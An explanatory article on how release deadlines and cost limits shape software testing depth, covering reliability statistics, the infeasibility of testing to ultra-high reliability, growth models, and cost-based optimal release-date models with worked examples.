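# How release pressure and cost limits shape testing depth in complex software

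## What testing and design assurance are

Software testing is running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Before release, developers nearly always test only a tiny part of what a program can do. Testing depth is how much of the program's possible behaviour they try before release, and how realistically. Deeper testing costs money in wages and in income lost while the product is unfinished. Someone is usually waiting for the release too, such as a customer with a contract or a manager who has announced a date. Confidence in a program can also come from design assurance, which is evidence that people built it correctly, drawn from its requirements, reviews, analysis and proof as well as from tests.

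### Faults and failures

A fault, or bug, is a mistake in a program's code or design. A failure happens when something triggers a fault, making the running system do the wrong thing.

Suppose a calendar program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The real rule leaves out most century years, so 2100 will have no 29 February. The fault is in the program from the day the programmer writes it, but the program handles every date from 1901 to 2099 correctly, so people could use it for decades without seeing a failure. It fails when someone enters a lease that runs past February 2100 and it counts one day too many.

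Unlike most machinery, software does not wear out. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) describes it as pure design, so all its failures result from human mistakes. A program that fails on a particular input will fail again whenever that input recurs with the same internal state and timing, until somebody removes the fault. Nobody knows which inputs will arrive or where the remaining faults are, so engineers state reliability as the probability that a system runs without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a program may be unreliable in an office where one function crashes daily, yet reliable in an office that never uses that function.

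The vocabulary varies between industries. *AC 25.1309-1B*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular on how aircraft makers can show that their systems are safe, uses "error" for a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. But it makes the same distinction between errors and the failures they may cause.

### Levels of testing

Programmers test at several scales. A unit test runs one small piece of code alone, such as the routine that decides whether a year is a leap year. An integration test runs a few pieces together, such as that routine and the code that displays the month. A system test runs the whole assembled program. An end-to-end test follows a user's task through every system involved. For example, it might check that when someone books a meeting on a phone, a server stores it and a colleague receives the invitation. Many engineers use the last two terms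 interchangeably.

Programmers use unit tests every day because they run quickly and give the same result each time. *Unit Testing*, a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, explains that when one fails, the programmer can usually see why. Their weakness is that the person who writes the test picks the data. *Larger Testing*, another chapter, warns that handmade data covers a narrow range of cases and reflects the biases of whoever made it. A programmer who has forgotten that century years are leap years only when divisible by 400 is unlikely to write a test for the year 2100.

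A unit test often replaces parts of a system that are awkward to use in a test, such as a database, with a simple stand-in called a test double. If the double and the real part behave differently, the test can pass while the product fails. Google's *Test Doubles* gives the extreme example of a stand-in database that ignores whatever a program stores and always returns nothing. The chapter acknowledges that a double often can't behave exactly like the real part, and recommends adding larger tests that use the real part.

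Integration tests catch some of these mismatches, but they miss anything outside the pieces under test, such as the load from thousands of simultaneous users. System and end-to-end tests come closer to real use but take longer to run. At Google, large tests have a default limit of 15 minutes or an hour, and some run for days, according to the O'Reilly chapter *Larger Testing*. Developers can therefore run fewer of them, and each follows only one of the many paths through the system. Even a test of the complete product runs on the developer's equipment rather than the customer's.

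*Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970) records a 1969 NATO conference in Rome at which J. D. Aron wanted to distinguish debugging from testing. He used "debugging" for one person finding mistakes in their own work and "testing" for a group's job, because no single programmer knew enough to test large sections of a system. He thought testing should never emphasize individual modules. A unit test will pass the kind of hurried repair that Roger Needham described at the conference as "locally right but globally wrong".

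### Why nobody can test everything

The obvious way to be sure of a program is exhaustive testing, which means trying every possible input and internal state. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated how long this would take for one small component, a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers in a computer his university had bought. Testing all 2^54 multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years.

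Hardware is now fast enough to run all 2^54 cases in his example, which would take about seven months at a billion tests a second. But programs now handle larger numbers too. A routine that takes two 64-bit inputs has 2^64 × 2^64 = 2^128 cases, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and testing them all at the same rate would take roughly 10^22 years. Even if a million machines shared the work, it would take 10^16 years, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

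That routine stores nothing between runs, but most programs do store information, and it affects what they do next. Each extra bit of stored information that can influence the result may double the number of cases. The FAA circular gives two reasons why exhaustive testing can fail for complex aircraft systems. Sometimes the number of tests is impractical, and sometimes engineers cannot determine all the possible states, including those of connected systems.

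Testers can sometimes try every possible input to a small component. A routine with a single 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion cases, which would take under five seconds at a billion tests a second. Hillel Wayne's essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* disputes the slogan in its title, arguing that trying every input proves correctness where there are few enough of them. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, agrees about small components but adds that a typical test of an entire system covers a "vanishingly small" share of scenarios.

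Testers therefore check only a sample of possible inputs. Sampling works well in other kinds of engineering because physical things mostly behave continuously. If a bridge carries ten tonnes and then twenty, it will carry fifteen. Software may not behave this way, because a difference of a single bit can send a program down another path. A calendar program that treats every fourth year as a leap year is right about 2096, wrong about 2100 and right again about 2104. Littlewood and Strigini write that, as a result, engineers usually cannot infer from failure-free running in one setting that software will behave well in another, similar one. At the Rome conference, Bernard Galler asked whether programmers could test the worst case, as engineers do. Peter Lucas, of IBM's Vienna laboratory, could see no way of specifying what that would be.

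If a programmer can see from the code that a program handles every year from 2001 to 2099 by the same steps, then testing one of those years gives some evidence about the others. Jackson's claim that a pass on one input tells you nothing about a similar input is therefore a little too strong for anyone who can read the code. Still, the test alone would not provide that evidence. Dijkstra himself argued that people have to use a mechanism's structure to demonstrate convincingly that it is correct, and that they cannot do so while they treat it as a black box and look only at what goes in and what comes out.

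Alan Perlis disagreed with Dijkstra at Rome. He argued that much of the complexity of programs was spurious and that a number of well-chosen test cases would be enough, though finding the right ones was the problem. He may well have been right about many programs. But knowing which cases are the right ones requires reasoning about how the program works, which is most of what Dijkstra wanted.

Dijkstra's reply in Rome in 1969, or at least the next remark in the printed record, became the best-known sentence on the subject: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." His *Notes* include a longer version as a corollary to the multiplier. Taken literally, the claim is too sweeping, as the 32-bit routine shows, but it holds for any system of useful size.

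### Design assurance

When testing alone is not enough, developers also need what the FAA calls development assurance. This means all the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Under the FAA's circular, aircraft makers can rely on this work where exhaustive testing is not feasible, and the work must be more rigorous when a malfunction could do more harm to the aeroplane.

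Design assurance begins with the requirements, which state what the system must do. Tests compare the program with somebody's idea of correct behaviour, so the program can pass them even if that idea is wrong. Jackson gives a simplified account of one such accident, in which an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993. Its designers had wanted to stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air, so the requirement allowed it only when sensors showed the wheels turning. The aircraft aquaplaned, the wheels did not turn, and the software withheld reverse thrust as required. The aircraft overran the runway. More tests against that requirement would not have revealed the mistake. Somebody had to check the assumption that the wheels would be turning whenever the aircraft was on the ground.

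The simplest method is review, in which people other than the author read the requirements, the design or the code and look for mistakes. Static analysis uses a tool to do part of this reading. The tool examines the code without running it and reports suspect patterns, such as a variable that the program uses before giving it a value. At Rome, Lowry argued that any significant advance in programming would need this sort of automated analysis. Warren Teitelman answered that however clever the analyser, it "doesn't know what the user really wants". His objection still largely holds. A tool can find code that contradicts itself or breaks a general rule, but it needs a statement of the code's purpose to find code that consistently does the wrong thing.

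The most thorough method is proof, a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification (a precise version of the requirements) for every input. Lucas told the Rome meeting that his laboratory had tried to prove that an IBM compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions) allocated storage correctly. The attempt exposed an error that both the compiler's writers and product testing had missed. When someone asked how often such obscure errors occur in practice, Lucas said that nobody knows, and that was his point. He thought the proof was cheaper than the repair, even if only one user ever encountered the fault. Tony Hoare, at the same meeting, called proving correctness laborious and expensive, but perhaps not a luxury for certain crucial parts of a program. A proof does not show that the specification itself is right, so one could have proved the Warsaw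 software correct against its specification.

The last part is traceability, which means developers keep a record that links each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can then spot a requirement that nobody tested, or code that serves no requirement.

An organisation can complete every review and form and still produce a bad program. Jackson found no strong evidence that using a given method establishes the quality of the result. He wants developers to state the few properties that matter most and then build a "dependability case", an argument with evidence that this particular system has them, which an outsider can check. For a radiotherapy machine, the property is that no patient receives an excessive dose, even if the machine is sometimes unavailable. Such a case costs money, and how much is worth spending depends on the harm a failure could do.

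### The 1968 conference and the decision to release

The modern debate over how to produce reliable software took shape in October 1968, when the NATO Science Committee brought more than fifty specialists from eleven countries to Garmisch, Germany. Naur and Randell (1969) report in *Software Engineering* that the organisers chose the phrase "software engineering" to be provocative, because it implied that programming lacked the theory and discipline of established engineering. Work on measuring reliability was just starting. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) dates the first mathematical model of software reliability to 1967.

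Some participants at Garmisch spoke of a "software crisis", while others thought this overblown. One participant, Hastings, worked with many large installations of IBM's operating system OS/360 and found their users reasonably satisfied. The historian Hellige (2006) calls the picture of crisis greatly exaggerated and useful to people who had remedies to offer. But even the doubters at Garmisch mostly agreed that the largest systems were in trouble. Fifty years later, in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering or The View from Garmisch*, Randell (2018) judged that packaged software, an industry that did not exist in 1968, had done very well, while some large made-to-order systems still had problems similar to those of 1968.

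Ascher Opler said that properly testing large programming systems was virtually impossible, though he thought a good evaluation was possible with enough machines and many months. Two other participants, Llewelyn and Wickens, complained that customers had to buy software almost as "an act of faith" in the supplier. Customers were already using OS/360 when, by Opler's account, one release was meant to correct 1,074 errors in it. Hastings remarked that many of these errors were trivial.

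In most companies, a project manager or an executive decides when a program is ready, and in a regulated field such as aviation an authority must also accept the evidence. The evidence they see is mostly a record of test progress. Nash, a speaker from IBM, showed a progress chart for a large extension to OS/360. His team had predicted in August how many test cases would succeed by each date. By mid-September the work was about two weeks behind, so they postponed the end date by four weeks. In October they fell behind again and caught up by working overtime. The chart showed managers how many of the planned tests had passed, but not how many faults were left or which of those the customers would trigger. Jackson treats a long list of repaired faults as a sign that there are more to find.

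People already disagreed about who should make the decision. A participant named Köhler wanted the people who would have to maintain a program to set the length of its field trial, and to extend it if the number of faults was not clearly falling. But customers also added to the pressure to release. When the computer maker CDC was overhauling one of its systems, all its users chose to take monthly updates that it had not fully integrated and tested rather than wait for the finished version.

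Those users at least had a choice. Often the people who decide on a release answer for the wages and lost income of each further day of testing, while much of the cost of a failure falls on others, which economists call an externality. At Garmisch, Glennie pleaded with manufacturers to stop using their customers as a means of testing. Galler pointed out that a typical user was in no position to reject a major system from a large manufacturer. Jackson, four decades later, describes users who have learned to blame themselves for software failures and to accept the burden of working around them. He also recalls a Chicago hospital that lost its entire pharmacy database one night and had to piece its medication records together from paper printouts at the nurses' stations.

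## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Testers can try only a sample of a program's possible inputs, so what they can claim about its reliability depends on the size of that sample. Even the best possible result, a run with no failures, supports a weaker claim than most people would guess.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails each test independently with the same small probability p. It will pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A program that fails once in 100 tests on average has a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row, so 100 straight passes are poor evidence that a program fails less often than that. Its chance of passing 300 in a row is only 5%.

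The upper bound on p, the probability of failure per test, at 95% confidence is the value that would give just a 5% chance of n tests passing without a failure. Cook (2010) gives the algebra in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, credits this rule of three to Louis (1981) and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

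At 95% confidence, 3,000 tests without a failure support the claim that a program fails less than once in 1,000 tests. The same claim at 99% confidence needs about 4,600 tests. At either level, a claim ten times stronger needs ten times as many tests. For a program that runs continuously, such as a flight-control program, testing is measured in hours, so 3,000 hours without a failure support a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 hours. The rule doesn't depend on how the program works or how carefully people built it, and it applies equally to the side effects of a drug or the rare failures of an AI model.

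### A million years of testing

The best-known requirement for critical systems on airliners is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The figure formally excludes software faults, but they argue that if it came from an analysis of acceptable risk, it would have to cover failures from every cause.

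In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to test for this sort of reliability in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They chose a target of a 10^-9 chance of failure in a 10-hour flight and assumed a constant failure rate, which makes the chance of failing within t hours 1 − e^(−t/μ), where μ is the mean time to failure. Setting that chance equal to 10^-9 for t = 10 gives a μ of about 10^10 hours.

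Someone testing a single copy would therefore wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure. Running more copies shortens the wait in proportion, to 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought that test budgets for such expensive systems rarely allowed more than ten copies. One failure is also too few for a good estimate. Testers who hoped to see none could use the rule of three instead, but they would need 3 × 10^10 hours without a failure, or 3.4 million years.

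### What repairs add

Those figures assume that the program never changes, but programmers repair the faults that testing reveals, so the program improves. A reliability growth model is a formula that predicts future failures from the rate at which testing has found faults. Companies sometimes use these models to pick a release date, and Butler and Finelli asked whether they could also shorten the million-year testing time.

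The data come from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program, A1, failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair, 0.26% after the third and 0.077% after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie fairly close to a straight line, on which each repair cuts the failure probability by about three quarters.

A flight-control computer that reads its inputs ten times a second handles 360,000 of them in a 10-hour flight, so the target is 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. If the straight-line trend continues, program A1 would reach that target after 23 repairs. The 23rd fault would appear only once in about 10^14 inputs, so at a tenth of a second per input, testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

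For A1, the model saves about 70% of the 1.1 million years, but only by extending the line eleven orders of magnitude beyond the last data point. It can't save much more, because the last fault programmers need to repair causes failures almost as rarely as the target allows.

Faults in commercial software differ widely in how often they cause failures. In 1984 E. N. Adams published figures on the faults in nine IBM products, and *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reprints them. Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by the average time one fault would take to cause a failure. These are the figures for the first product. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives each class's share of failures before any repairs.

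| Average time for one fault to cause a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,583 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 158 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

About a third of this product's faults would each cause a failure once in 5,000 years of running, and the proportion is almost the same in the other eight products. Together these faults cause less than 1% of the product's failures. The two most troublesome classes contain 2% of the faults and cause two thirds of the failures.

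Testing therefore tends to find the faults that cause the most failures first, and progress then slows sharply. Suppose testers ran this product for 100 machine-years under realistic conditions, and programmers repaired every fault that appeared without adding new ones. On Adams's figures, they would remove about 90% of the original failure rate. A second 100 machine-years would remove only about another 3%. A customer with one machine would never encounter most of the remaining faults, but a vendor with 5,000 customers could expect each of the rarest ones to cause a failure somewhere about once a year.

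Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system too. After 6,380 seconds of testing and 40 failures, a growth model estimated the mean time to the next failure at 289 seconds. After 74,364 seconds and 130 failures, the estimate was 1,054 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much testing had increased the estimated time to the next failure less than fourfold.

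Bishop and Bloomfield use a different kind of model to derive a worst case in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. A fault with failure rate λ survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−λt), so on average it contributes λe^(−λt) to the failure rate afterwards. This contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e about 2.718. Testers have probably already found faults with higher failure rates, and faults with lower rates add little. A program that starts with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et) after t hours of testing.

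This bound is attractive because it does not extrapolate from observed failures, though someone has to estimate N. But it improves only in proportion to test time, so a program that starts with ten faults needs about 420,000 years of testing to bring the bound down to 10^-9 per hour.

Most growth models also assume that every repair works, or average out the ones that don't. This matters for safety because a bad repair can make a program far less reliable than it was. Littlewood suggests that the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only its clean running since the last repair. This means using the arithmetic of clean runs again.

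### Belief before the test

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli by Bayesian reasoning, which revises a person's initial beliefs in light of test results. They first considered an observer with no useful prior knowledge who has seen a program run for T hours without failure. For this observer, the chance that it survives another t hours is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50:50 chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. To have even odds of another 10^9 hours without failure, the observer must already have seen 10^9 hours without failure.

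Most engineers do have some prior knowledge, such as experience with similar systems. So the paper also examines what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In one example, the observer must already put that chance at 46%, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

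A development method's past success gives only limited confidence that the next system will be ultra-reliable. Suppose a method has produced an ultra-reliable system on each of its n previous uses. An observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Few methods have a documented record as good as eight successes out of eight, and even that record would leave a 10% chance that the new system misses its target.

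### Faster tests and lower targets

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that handle very few inputs during a mission, because the testing time needed depends on the number of inputs. If a system receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from 1.1 million years to 32 years. At one input a day, it drops to 16 months. They did not think this would help with aircraft, because nobody can slow down a flight-control system to make testing easier, and slower systems usually need longer to process each input.

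Statistical testing helps with the protection system of a nuclear reactor, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. For the British power station Sizewell B, the protection software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that experts thought the evidence too weak for this but good enough for one in 1,000, which proved sufficient when engineers re-examined the safety of the whole plant. The plant also had a much simpler hard-wired backup. Supporting a claim of one in 1,000 at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, say that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this level of reliability with high confidence.

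Under British nuclear guidelines, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so any greater safety had to come from separate protection. But some targets have become more demanding. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that a proposed British reactor needed a protection system that failed at most once in 10^9 demands. The equivalent figure for Sizewell B had been one in 10^7, presumably for the software and its backup together.

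They thought their basic message still held, though they denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford, and computing had become much cheaper. A million simulated copies of a flight controller, running at normal speed, would complete Butler and Finelli's 10^10 hours in about 14 months. But testers would then have to trust both the simulator and the test oracle, which decides whether each answer is right. If the oracle accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, running more tests won't expose the error.

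Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should put a number on reliability wherever they can. The paper gives the example of a system that fails if component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 10^-5 and the backup 10^-2. Engineers who can't measure the program's failure rate may assign it an absurdly low one, such as 10^-31, which makes C look like the weak point. But if the best rate they can justify for the program is also 10^-2, the program and backup together fail at a rate of 10^-4, ten times that of C, so the money should be spent on them instead.

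Ashmore calculates that 4.61 million passed tests support a claimed failure probability of one in a million at 99% confidence. His test rig ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a single core could finish in four hours. Checking results with the oracle took nearly all of that time, since the program alone could run about a million cases a second. Ashmore accepts that the method won't suit all software. For real-time control software, supporting a failure probability of one in a million per hour at the same confidence would take 4.61 million hours of testing.

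### Evidence from the design

One way to use design evidence is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose the output by vote. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two of them will fail together on only about 3 × 10^-12 of inputs, and testers could establish each version's one-in-a-million failure rate in a few hours. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood's explanation is that programmers tend to make similar mistakes and that some inputs are hard for everyone.

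Voting still helps, but it is hard to know how much it helps in a particular system, because measuring how often versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the whole system. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10^5 hours and that fail together once in 10^7 hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures, and anyone who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

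Littlewood has a more promising idea, at least for safety systems with a complex main program and a simple backup. Testing might show that the main program fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and proof and review might leave experts 99% sure that the backup has no faults. If we cautiously assume that a faulty backup fails whenever the main program does, the chance of both failing is 10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6 per demand. At 99% confidence, tests alone would need about 4.6 million failure-free demands to support that claim, whereas this method needs 46,000 and a convincing proof. The experts' 99% is still a matter of judgement. The method also assumes that a fault in the backup doesn't make the main program more likely to fail, which is easier to accept than assuming that two faulty programs fail independently.

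Believing that a program may have no faults can also protect the value of a long run of tests without failure. If the tests are too similar, such a run may mean only that testers have tried the same thing many times, and extending it can even lower a cautious assessor's confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that this cannot happen for an assessor who starts out 70% confident that a reactor protection system has no faults. In a related approach, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the most pessimistic prediction that a range of prior beliefs would allow.

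Some engineers would rather give up most of these statistics. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. They prefer formal methods (mathematical proof and related techniques), backed up by tests where necessary. Tudor's company makes a tool for formal methods. They also say that in almost 30 years, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard DO-178B or its successor failed to meet its requirements.

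Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples break the conditions under which the statistical model applies. Littlewood and Strigini call leaving some dates out of the sample a textbook mistake. That is fair, but testers make such mistakes when they don't know which conditions matter. The objection doesn't reduce the amount of testing required, and it means that a run without failures may be weaker evidence of reliability than the rule of three implies.

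Airlines built their impressive record after the aircraft had entered service. There were about 27,000 commercial jets in 2021. If each flies 3,300 hours a year, roughly the rate implied by Littlewood and Strigini's example of 1,000 aircraft, the fleet needs 11 years to accumulate 10^9 hours, and 33 years to support a claimed failure rate of 10^-9 per hour at 95% confidence. Those aircraft carry many different programs, so evidence for any one program builds up more slowly.

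### What more time would buy

Suppose a manufacturer has ten flight-control units to test and a year until launch. If no unit fails, the tests will yield 87,600 failure-free hours, enough to claim a failure rate below about 3.4 × 10^-5 per hour. If the launch could wait and the tests ran for ten years, the claim would improve to 3.4 × 10^-6, still about 3,400 times too weak for a requirement of 10^-9. Meeting that requirement would take the ten units about 34,000 years. For a system like this, almost all of the shortfall in testing comes from the number of hours required, and no plausible relaxation of deadlines or budgets would remove it. Simulation could supply the hours, but doubts about the simulator would remain.

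More modest reliability targets are practical to test. A protection system that may fail once in 1,000 demands needs a few thousand realistic tests, and if its developers run only 300, the reason is money, time or the difficulty of making the tests realistic. Most commercial software has no numerical target, but there too early testing reduces the failure rate far more than later testing. Based on the figures for Adams's first product, 10 machine-years of testing and repair would leave 29% of the original failure rate, and 100 machine-years would leave 10%. With 100 machines, this testing would take five weeks and a year respectively. A company that chooses to release after five weeks instead of a year gives its customers about three times as many failures.

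## When releasing is cheaper than testing longer

Whether that company should wait the year depends on what the delay would cost, what the extra failures would cost, and who would pay for them. Since about 1980, researchers have built models that add up these costs to find the release date with the lowest total.

### The cheapest release date

Goel and Okumoto were the first to solve this problem for software, in 1980, according to Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*. They started from a reliability growth model in which every fault is equally easy to find and programmers repair each one as soon as it turns up. If a program has a faults and testers find each at a rate of b per day, the number they can expect to have found by day t is

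m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

Testers find many faults at first, then fewer and fewer as the supply runs down.

Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, set out the costs. Repairing a fault costs c1 during testing and a larger amount, c2, after release. Each day of testing costs c3, which can include a penalty for late delivery. If a company releases the program on day T and customers use it until day L, the total cost is

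C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·[m(L) − m(T)] + c3·T.

One more day of testing around day T finds about ab·e^(−bT) faults, and each of them saves c2 − c1, because programmers repair it early instead of late. The day is worth its cost while this saving is more than c3. The cheapest release date is therefore the one at which the two are equal:

ab·e^(−bT)·(c2 − c1) = c3, which gives T = (1/b)·ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3].

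If even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, the cheapest policy is not to test at all. The company should never release the program if late repairs are so expensive that the formula gives a T greater than L.

Suppose a program starts with 1,250 faults and testers find each at a rate of 0.02 a day, so that a fault takes 50 days to find on average. Suppose also that the extra cost of a late repair, c2 − c1, is one unit, and that a day of delay costs the same. On the first day testers find about 25 faults, which saves about 25 units and costs one. By day 161 they are finding only about one fault a day, so the saving equals the cost of the delay, and about 50 faults are left.

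Releasing on day 161 costs 161 units for delay and 50 for late repairs, or 211 in all. This excludes c1, which the company pays for every fault regardless of when it releases. The exact day matters little, since releasing 20 days earlier or later adds only about four units. But releasing 80 days too early adds almost 120 units, while releasing 80 days too late adds 40.

### A rule that needs no fault count

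In practice, a company doesn't know how many faults its program starts with. Dalal and Mallows (1988) derived a stopping rule that doesn't need this number. Their f (the daily cost of delay), c (the extra cost of a late repair) and μ (the discovery rate) correspond to c3, c2 − c1 and b above. They explained in *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) that the cost of testing can include a lost business opportunity, and the cost of releasing can include customers' dissatisfaction.

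Suppose testers have found k faults by day t. At a constant discovery rate, they should have found a share 1 − e^(−μt) of all the faults, so the estimated number left is k/(e^(μt) − 1). The next day of testing should find about μ times that number, and each find saves c. Testing stops paying for itself when the saving falls to f, so the rule is to stop as soon as

k ≤ (f/c)·(e^(μt) − 1)/μ.

At that point the expected number of faults left is f/(cμ). In the example this is 1/0.02 = 50, as before. This number does not depend on how many faults the program started with. A program that started with 2,500 faults would need another 35 days of testing, but the company should still release it with about 50 left.

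*When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, a later note with the same title as Dalal and Mallows's paper, applies their rule to simulated data. With f/c set at 5, the rule stopped testing on day 82, after testers had found 989 faults. The estimated discovery rate was slightly too low, but the estimate of 261 remaining faults was exactly right. This was an easy test, because the simulated faults met all the rule's assumptions.

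### When customers pay for the failures

A company might have an f/c of 5 because delay is five times as expensive, perhaps because it has to release in time for a selling season. If so, releasing near day 80 with 250 faults left may be the best decision for everyone. But the ratio is also 5 if delay still costs one unit a day and the company bears only a fifth of c, with its customers bearing the rest. The company then chooses the same release date, but most of the cost of that choice falls on its customers.

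The table shows the cost, in the same units, for makers who bear different shares of c. The true cost of a late repair is one unit in every row.

| Share of c the maker bears | Maker's f/c | Release day | Faults left | Cost to maker | Cost to others | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 161 | 50 | 211 | 0 | 211 |
| Half | 2 | 126 | 100 | 176 | 50 | 226 |
| One fifth | 5 | 80 | 250 | 130 | 200 | 330 |
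| One twenty-fifth | 25 | 0 | 1,250 | 50 | 1,200 | 1,250 |

A maker who bears a fifth of c saves about 40 units by releasing on day 80 instead of day 161, but its customers lose 160, and the total cost rises from 211 units to 330. The maker has applied the formula correctly to the costs it pays. At an f/c of 25, the first day of testing barely covers its cost, so the maker might as well release at once.

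Most of the waste would disappear if the maker bore a larger share of the cost, even if it did not bear all of it. For example, if legal liability raised the maker's share from a fifth to a half, the maker would test until day 126 and the total cost would fall to 226 units.

This comparison assumes that only the maker loses from delay, but customers also lose something while they wait for a useful program, and a maker who ignores their loss may test for too long. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) cites a 2006 model by Arora and colleagues in which a monopolist releases later, and with fewer faults, than would be best for society. Whether customers lose more from waiting or from faults depends on the product. A company loses little by waiting for a payroll program slightly better than its current one, but it loses a good deal if the new program pays its staff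 the wrong amounts.

### Testing the assumptions

Both models assume that all faults are equally easy to find, which Adams's figures for IBM products contradict. A company that estimates μ from early results, while testers are still finding the easy faults, will expect the rest to turn up sooner than they do. This mistake may cost the company little if the tests resemble real use, because any one customer will rarely encounter the remaining faults.

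The models also depend on faults turning up independently, but one fault can hide another. If a program crashes on its opening screen, testers can't find the faults on later screens until somebody fixes the crash. Awasthi and Chaudhary describe a model by Ohba that allows for this, in which discoveries start slowly, speed up and then tail off. A company that mistook the slow start for a shortage of faults would stop testing much too early.

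*When Should One Stop Testing Software?* points out that programmers sometimes introduce new faults while repairing old ones. If one repair in five introduces a new fault, getting the example program down to 50 faults takes 201 days instead of 161. Programmers may also still be adding features. In *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, Dalal and McIntosh (1994) say the common assumption that code stays frozen during testing is usually unwarranted, and they offer a version of the theory for code that changes.

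Researchers have corrected many of these flaws one at a time. For example, *Integrating Human Learning Factors and Bayesian Analysis Into Software Reliability Growth Models* (Fang, Ma and Kuo, 2025) allows for imperfect repairs and uses Bayesian analysis to choose the release date. But each refinement adds quantities to estimate, and even the simple models are hard to apply.

Nagaraju and Fiondella show how hard it is to pick the cheapest release date while testing is still under way. They used a test record of 397 faults and assumed that a repair cost $100 before release and $15,000 after it, and that each unit of testing time cost $20. They then recalculated the Goel–Okumoto release date repeatedly as the record grew, as a real company would have to. A company following the formula would first have released at time 30,500, but with hindsight the cheapest time was 79,397. Releasing at 30,500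 would have cost 21% more than the minimum. Waiting until time 51,000, after about 40 checks in a row had favored release, would have cut the excess to 0.3%. They counted only the faults in the record and admit that the program probably had others.

The cost of a late repair is uncertain too. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 faults that escaped testing in open-source projects with the same number that testing had caught. Developers took a median of 14 days to close a report of a fault caught before release, compared with 25 days for escaped faults in C and C++ programs and 28 days in Java programs. The number of people involved hardly differed. Days to close a report are only a rough guide to labour, but these figures suggest that a late repair takes perhaps twice as much work as an early one, whereas Nagaraju and Fiondella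 assumed that it costs 150 times as much money. If c is very large, most of it is probably the damage that failures do to customers, which the maker's accounts are unlikely to record in full.

### One very expensive fault

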